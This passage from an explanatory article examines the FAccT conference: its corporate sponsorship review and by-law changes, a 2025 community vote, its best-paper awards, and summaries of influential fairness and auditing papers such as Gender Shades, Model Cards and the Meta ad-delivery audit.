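The Executive Committee commissioned the review after a dispute among the organisers. Members of the Steering Committee debated sponsorship by email in late 2021, and the Executive Committee then received a letter of concern. Four Steering Committee members, including Michael Veale, later asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the people who wrote and approved the sponsorship policy. Barocas, one of the reviewers, worked for Microsoft, and the review acknowledges that he was "himself conflicted".

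Barocas and Hildebrandt found that 18 of the 72 Steering Committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. Seven of them had ties to Microsoft alone. On the Executive Committee, it was two of the six members.

They advised against detailed criteria for choosing sponsors because these would exclude some acceptable companies, admit some unacceptable ones, and lead to legalistic arguments. Any company that passed could also cite the result as proof of good conduct. They preferred to let the chairs make the initial choice, keep the vote for contested cases, and state that accepting money does not imply endorsement. This is practical, but it leaves the Steering Committee with much the same discretion that produced the inconsistent votes of 2022.

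On 26 October 2023, after a vote by the Steering Committee, ACM FAccT wrote several of the recommendations into its by-laws:

- Sponsorship chairs should aim to get no more than 20% of sponsorship money from any one sponsor.
- The conference should post its income online, with the amount each sponsor gave and the benefits it received, along with its expenses by category.
- Members of the Steering Committee must disclose their employers, funders and financial interests, as members of the Executive Committee already had to.
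- Nobody who works for a company may join the Executive Committee while another company employee is serving on it, and no two members may come from the same institution.

The 20% target changes little, because each of the four largest sponsors in 2022 gave 20.5%, and five companies could supply all of the money without exceeding the target. Barocas and Hildebrandt had also proposed quotas for the share of money from industry, a limit of two Steering Committee members per organisation, and a ban on anyone voting about a sponsor if they worked for it or for a direct competitor. The changes recorded in the by-laws include none of these proposals.

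The organisers have only partly kept the promise to publish accounts. Under the current sponsorship policy, the general chairs present a projected budget at the conference's town hall meeting and share the final figures on the conference's Slack, a private messaging service, once the ACM has closed the books. Members can see where the money went, but the promise was that accounts would be "posted online", which would ordinarily mean on a public web page. No public breakdown by sponsor seems to exist for any year after 2022.

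Two other rules have become looser. New sponsors used to face an automatic vote, but now, like returning ones, they go to a ballot only if two members object. The organisers have also softened their position on corporate hospitality. Young and colleagues had criticised company receptions held alongside the conference, such as a Facebook party in Barcelona in 2020. The 2023 edition of FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* barred sponsors from organising parties or events in conjunction with the meeting. In the current policy, the organisers say they are reviewing the matter and do not support events for recruitment or brand promotion.

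### The 2025 community vote

At the town hall in Athens in June 2025, an attendee raised concerns about FAccT's corporate funding and received a standing ovation. Dudy and colleagues, who were there, could compare that reaction with a larger, anonymous vote.

They had started the vote with a CRAFT session at the same conference. Six participants, working in pairs, wrote 33 statements by completing openings such as "FAccT should" and "FAccT is not doing well in". The researchers put these on Polis, an online platform where people can agree, disagree or pass on each statement and add their own, but cannot reply to one another directly. When voting closed on 1 August, 128 people had voted on a final list of 59 statements.

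Several statements dealt with company money, including one that FAccT should not accept sponsorship from big corporations and another that it should take only the minimum industry funding it needs to operate. Dudy and colleagues found no consensus on how much corporate funding or presence was appropriate, and listed funding among the subjects that needed more discussion. The ovation had made opinion look much more united than it was, perhaps because people find it harder to stay seated among standing colleagues than to click "disagree" in private.

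The vote was clear on one statement about money, which proposed that FAccT minimise its reliance on sponsorship by ending financial support for all attendees. 3% agreed, 72% disagreed and 25% passed. This is good evidence that voters valued the grants, but weaker evidence that they accepted corporate sponsors, because the statement combined the two questions. Someone who wanted the grants to be funded by foundations, or by higher fees for company employees, would also have voted against it.

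The voters were not a representative sample either. Dudy and colleagues recruited them through the conference's mailing list and Slack, and their number equalled about 6.5% of the main Slack channel's membership. Voting was anonymous, so the researchers could not tell who had taken part, and someone could have voted more than once from different devices. Only nine people returned to vote on newer statements, so those received far fewer votes than the original 33.

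## What the best-known papers found, and what studies of the conference show

### The best-paper awards

FAccT gives several best-paper awards each year. A panel picks the winners from nominations, with advice from reviewers, area chairs and the programme chairs (ACM FAccT, 2026). Alexandra Chouldechova, who won in 2018, chaired the 2025 panel. Its members included Krafft, who co-wrote the paper on corporate capture (ACM FAccT, *Announcing Best Paper Awards*).

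The award categories have changed. The first two prizes were for a technical paper and for a technical paper that was also interdisciplinary. In 2022 the organisers gave two "distinguished paper" awards and two more for students, listed in ACM FAccT's *Distinguished Paper Award*. The 2019 entry below comes from Harvard EconCS Group's *Best Technical and Interdisciplinary Paper award at FAT\* 2019* (2019). The 2023 entries come from Michigan Tech's *Grad Student Zichong Wang Receives Best Paper Award at ACM FAccT Conference* (2023) and an announcement by Stanford RegLab. 2019 and 2023 may have had other winners. The table has no entries for 2020, 2021 or 2026.

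| Year | Paper | Authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | The Cost of Fairness in Binary Classification | Menon and Williamson |
| 2018 | A Case Study of Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making in Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| 2019 | Disparate Interactions | Green and Chen |
| 2022 | Fairness-aware Model-agnostic Positive and Unlabeled Learning | Wu and He |
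| 2022 | The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research | Birhane and colleagues |
| 2022 (student) | Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services | Scott and colleagues |
| 2022 (student) | Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML | Suresh and colleagues |
| 2023 | The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff | Gupta and colleagues |
| 2023 | Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams | Wang and colleagues |
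| 2024 | Algorithmic Pluralism | Jain and colleagues |
| 2024 | Auditing Work | Groves and colleagues |
| 2024 | Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job | Madaio and colleagues |
| 2024 | Real Risks of Fake Data | Whitney and Norman |
| 2024 | Akal Badi ya Bias | Hada and colleagues |
| 2024 | Recommend Me? | Smith and colleagues |
| 2025 | "You Cannot Sound Like GPT" | Lepp and Smith |
| 2025 | External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery | Imana and colleagues |
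| 2025 | A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality of Service Harms | Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke |

Some of the conference's most famous papers won no award. "Gender Shades" has no award label in ACM FAccT's 2018 programme, and "Careless Whisper" has none in its 2024 list, although newspapers covered the paper's finding that OpenAI's speech-to-text software invented phrases in about 1% of transcripts. This is not very surprising, since a panel has to judge papers before anyone knows how influential they will be.

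### Three influential papers

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They labelled each face by sex and rated its skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. They then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

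The products were right for 88% to 94% of faces overall, but their error rates ranged from at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men to as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Checking sex and skin type separately would have missed much of this difference, because the errors were concentrated among women with darker skin.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. Their follow-up paper, "Actionable Auditing", won a prize at AIES, a separate conference on AI and ethics (AIES, *Awards*, 2019).

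| Company | Error for lighter-skinned men, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, second audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | – | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | – | 22.5% |

The three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named all improved, while the two companies tested for the first time did about as badly as the original three had at first. That suggests public criticism worked, although the comparison was not a controlled experiment and the named companies knew what kind of faces to expect. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to US police. "Gender Shades" had helped to make the case against the technology,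 but the companies were also under other pressures.

A company can respond to the audit by making face analysis equally accurate for everyone, but this doesn't help people who object to being analysed at all.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues proposed a short document, to accompany a trained model, in which developers could disclose such differences themselves. It includes who made the model, what it is for, the data used to train and test it, and how well it performs for different groups of people. One of the paper's two sample cards showed that a smile-detection program was unusually likely to classify older men as smiling when they were not.

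The model card format spread widely. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, built it into its pages, and large developers now publish much longer "system cards" with their major releases. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that their quality was uneven. Developers usually filled in the section on training but most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, which are the parts an outsider would need most.

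*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues, is the paper that led to the departures from Google. Mitchell is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper uses earlier research, not new experiments, to argue that developers should consider the drawbacks of ever larger language models before building them.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses the energy used to train language models and the difficulty of checking vast quantities of text from the internet. Such text overrepresents some people. GPT-2's developers, for example, collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. Removing pages that contain sexual words, a common way to clean the data, can also remove places where gay and transgender people talk to one another. The paper recommends collecting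 less text, choosing it carefully and documenting it.

Their last argument gave the paper its title. They wrote that a language model strings together words according to how they occur in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". People read meaning into the result because it is fluent, and may therefore trust it more than they should.

The paper's warnings about undocumented data and misplaced trust have held up well, but its energy figures have not. It cited an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one especially computation-heavy way of developing a model. David Patterson and colleagues at Google, who had an interest in the answer but also had the company's own data, later calculated that the true figure was about 88 times smaller, or just over three tonnes.

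The parrot metaphor is harder to judge. Many people used it as a prediction of what language models would be able to do, and as a prediction it was misleading. Language models have since proved mathematical theorems that no person had proved, so they do more than repeat pieces of their training text. But Bender's point was about meaning, and a philosopher could accept that a system solves hard problems and still deny that it understands them.

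### An outside test of Meta's advertising

Basileal Imana and colleagues won a 2025 award for work in the tradition of "Gender Shades". They examined a company's existing remedy for discrimination.

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses an eligible audience, and Meta's software selects which of those people see the ad. The software favours people who seem likely to respond, so an ad for flats that is open to everyone may still go mainly to one sex or race. The US Department of Justice sued Meta over its housing ads, and in a June 2022 settlement Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which it introduced in January 2023.

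After some people have seen a housing ad, the system compares the mix of sexes and estimated races among them with the mix in the eligible audience. If a group is underrepresented among those viewers, the system adjusts its bids for the advertiser so that the group sees more of the ad's later showings. By the end of 2023, the gap between the two audiences had to be no more than ten percentage points for 91.7% of the ads covered when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by race.

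The weakness in these terms is that they count impressions, meaning the times an ad appears on a screen, rather than people. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for an ad, and 600 men and 400 women each see it once. Women are half of the audience but get 40% of the impressions, which is a gap of ten points. Meta could close it in three ways:

- It could show the ad to 200 more women, which is what the settlement was meant to achieve.
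- It could show the ad to 200 fewer men. The split would then be equal, but no woman would have gained anything.
- It could show the ad a second time to 200 of the women who had already seen it. Women would get 600 of the 1,200 impressions, yet still only 400 of them would have seen the ad.

All three would satisfy the settlement. Imana and colleagues pointed out that its terms also allowed Meta to apply the system only to small advertisers.

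They then tested the system by buying real ads, using only the tools open to any advertiser. The system narrowed the gaps between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a landlord with a fixed budget reached fewer people and the public saw fewer ads for housing. If the cost per person rises from $1 to $1.25, for instance, $100 reaches 80 people instead of 100.

The researchers also tried a simpler method of their own. It reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less, so fairness did not require the extra expense. This is the study's most useful finding, because a company can otherwise defend almost any weak remedy by saying a better one would cost too much. However, outsiders can only test their own ads, and Meta has far better data on how the system treats everyone else's.

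Meta and Amazon both sponsored the conference that year, and Amazon's shopping assistant was the subject of another of the three winning papers. Two prizes for work critical of sponsors' products are evidence against the idea that sponsors receive lenient treatment, though prizes provide little evidence about which studies researchers never begin.

### The other 2025 winners and a hiring law

Emma Harvey, Rene Kizilcec and Allison Koenecke studied whether chatbots serve people equally well in different dialects. Earlier audits had mostly given language models existing passages of text, which is not how customers use a chatbot. The researchers instead wrote shopping questions in standard American English, used software to convert them into five other varieties, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and put the questions to Amazon's assistant, Rufus.

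Rufus gave worse answers to the questions in those dialects, especially when a question left out the verb "is", as in "this jacket machine washable?" Leaving out "is" in this way is ordinary grammar in African American English. Anyone can repeat the method with another chatbot, because it requires only the access a customer has. Its main weakness is that software applies the rules of a dialect more mechanically than speakers do, so real customers may be easier to understand.

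To study prejudice about language in computer science, Haley Lepp and Daniel Smith analysed how reviewers criticised the clarity of writing in almost 80,000 reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Authors at institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken fared significantly worse. Some of their papers may have been harder to read, so it is unclear from the reviews alone how much of this was bias.

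The pattern barely changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, even though ChatGPT can correct anyone's English. To find out why, Lepp and Smith interviewed 14 participants from five continents. Reviewers said they associated certain writing habits with certain nationalities, and those nationalities with weaker research. Some now treated prose that sounded like ChatGPT as a sign that the author was not a native English speaker. Authors had noticed this and tried not to sound like ChatGPT. A year later, FAccT's own reviewers were looking for machine-written text, and this study suggests that such suspicions are most likely to hurt non-native English speakers.

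In one of the six winning papers in 2024, Lara Groves and colleagues examined whether the law can make companies accept audits. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish the results. The researchers interviewed 16 experts and people working under the law, and concluded that it had failed to create a working system of audits. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Companies and auditors settled these questions themselves, in ways that did little for job applicants. The dispute over the Pymetrics audit had raised the same problem of auditor independence two years earlier.

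Another paper at that meeting supports them with numbers. Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers could decide for themselves whether it applied to them. The public therefore could not tell whether a company had no tool to report or was ignoring the law.

In another winning paper from 2024, Shomik Jain and colleagues argued for "algorithmic pluralism", a state in which no set of algorithms severely limits anyone's access to opportunity. An applicant can recover from an unfair rejection by one employer much more easily than from the same rejection by every employer. They also proposed several ways to achieve this pluralism, according to MIT's *LIDS researchers win best paper award at ACM FAcct*.

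### What studies of FAccT's own papers show

Researchers at the conference have also used these methods to study their own field. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, whose paper won an award in 2022, read 100 highly cited machine-learning papers from two other conferences. Only 15 of those papers connected their work to a social need, and one discussed possible harm. They usually justified the work by its performance, efficiency and novelty.

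In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Benjamin Laufer and colleagues sorted the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic, method, dataset and discipline, and traced which works cited which. They also surveyed people connected with the conference about its values and habits. Their main concern was the large gaps between published research and any benefit outside universities. Such a survey mostly reaches people who have stayed, so it probably understates the complaints of those who left.

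*WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) gives the clearest numbers on where the people studied in FAccT papers come from. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a label psychologists coined for the unusual minority of people on whom they do most of their research. Ali Akbar Septiandri and colleagues reviewed the 416 papers FAccT published from 2018 to 2022 and found 128 that used data about people whose country they could identify. In 84% of those papers, all the people came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

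A study by Sebastian Linxen and colleagues (2021) found an equivalent figure of 73% for CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. The two teams did not count in exactly the same way, so the eleven-point difference is only a rough guide, but FAccT evidently did no better than CHI, which makes fewer claims about justice.

Reused data is probably a large part of the reason. Septiandri and colleagues found that almost all the variety came from researchers who interviewed or surveyed people themselves. Much fairness research instead relies on a few public datasets, such as criminal records from one county in Florida, because they are free and allow comparison with earlier work.

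Recent prizes show some signs of change. One of the 2024 winners, "Akal Badi ya Bias", is about gender bias in Hindi language technology and included fieldwork in rural and low-income communities. In 2025 the panel gave honourable mentions to a review that found similar gaps in audits of online platforms and to a project that collected data about food with the help of local communities. But prizes are a poor measure of the whole programme, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 count.

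Some authors respond to the problem of perspective with a positionality statement, a short note on how their background may have shaped their work. *Disclosure without Engagement* (2025), a review of these statements in FAccT papers, criticises them because authors tend to say who they are without explaining how this affected the research. A reader learns, for example, that an author is a white woman at an American university, but not whether this influenced her choice of questions or participants.

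The conference's rules make this more likely. ACM FAccT tells authors to leave the statement out of the review version if it might identify them, so reviewers seldom see one and cannot ask for a better one. The rule is hard to avoid while review is anonymous, but it means authors usually add their reflections after the research is finished and the decision has been made.

### The argument that FAccT undermines its own principles

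In *CounterFAccTual* (2022), Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald argued that the conference's research makes fairness, accountability and transparency harder to achieve, because it concentrates on the design of systems although the outcomes depend mostly on how those systems are put into use.

Gansky and McDonald start from what happens to a system after it is designed. Whether a benefits agency treats claimants fairly depends mostly on what its staff do with a prediction, whether claimants can appeal, and whether anyone has the power to make the agency stop. They wrote that researchers at FAccT concentrate on design, where they have the least influence over these things. The better researchers know that context matters, and try to record it in documents that accompany the data or the model, such as model cards. Gansky and McDonald called this approach "metadata maximalism".

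They objected that a document cannot convey a context. Its writers decide what to include, and people who later use the model don't have to read or obey it. A developer can still cite the document as proof that it acted responsibly. Research meant to hold developers accountable then gives them more authority over how others understand their systems.

Later evidence supports much of this. Developers skip the sections on limitations, and most New York employers published nothing when the law let them decide whether it applied to them. Meta's system shows that a technical remedy can meet its target and still do little for the people it was meant to help.

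But the same evidence comes largely from FAccT. The studies of Meta and of the New York law are about systems in use and the institutions around them, which Gansky and McDonald wanted researchers to study. By 2026, far fewer accepted papers were mainly about developing systems than about evaluating them or about how people experience them. Gansky and McDonald's description fitted the early conference, with its mostly technical tracks, better than the present one.

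They also underrate how useful documents are once someone has the power to demand them. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and regulators can fine companies that do not provide it. A regulator needs a written statement of a system's purpose before it can show that a company has misused the system. Model cards were voluntary when Mitchell and her colleagues proposed them, but they gave developers and lawmakers a format to start from.
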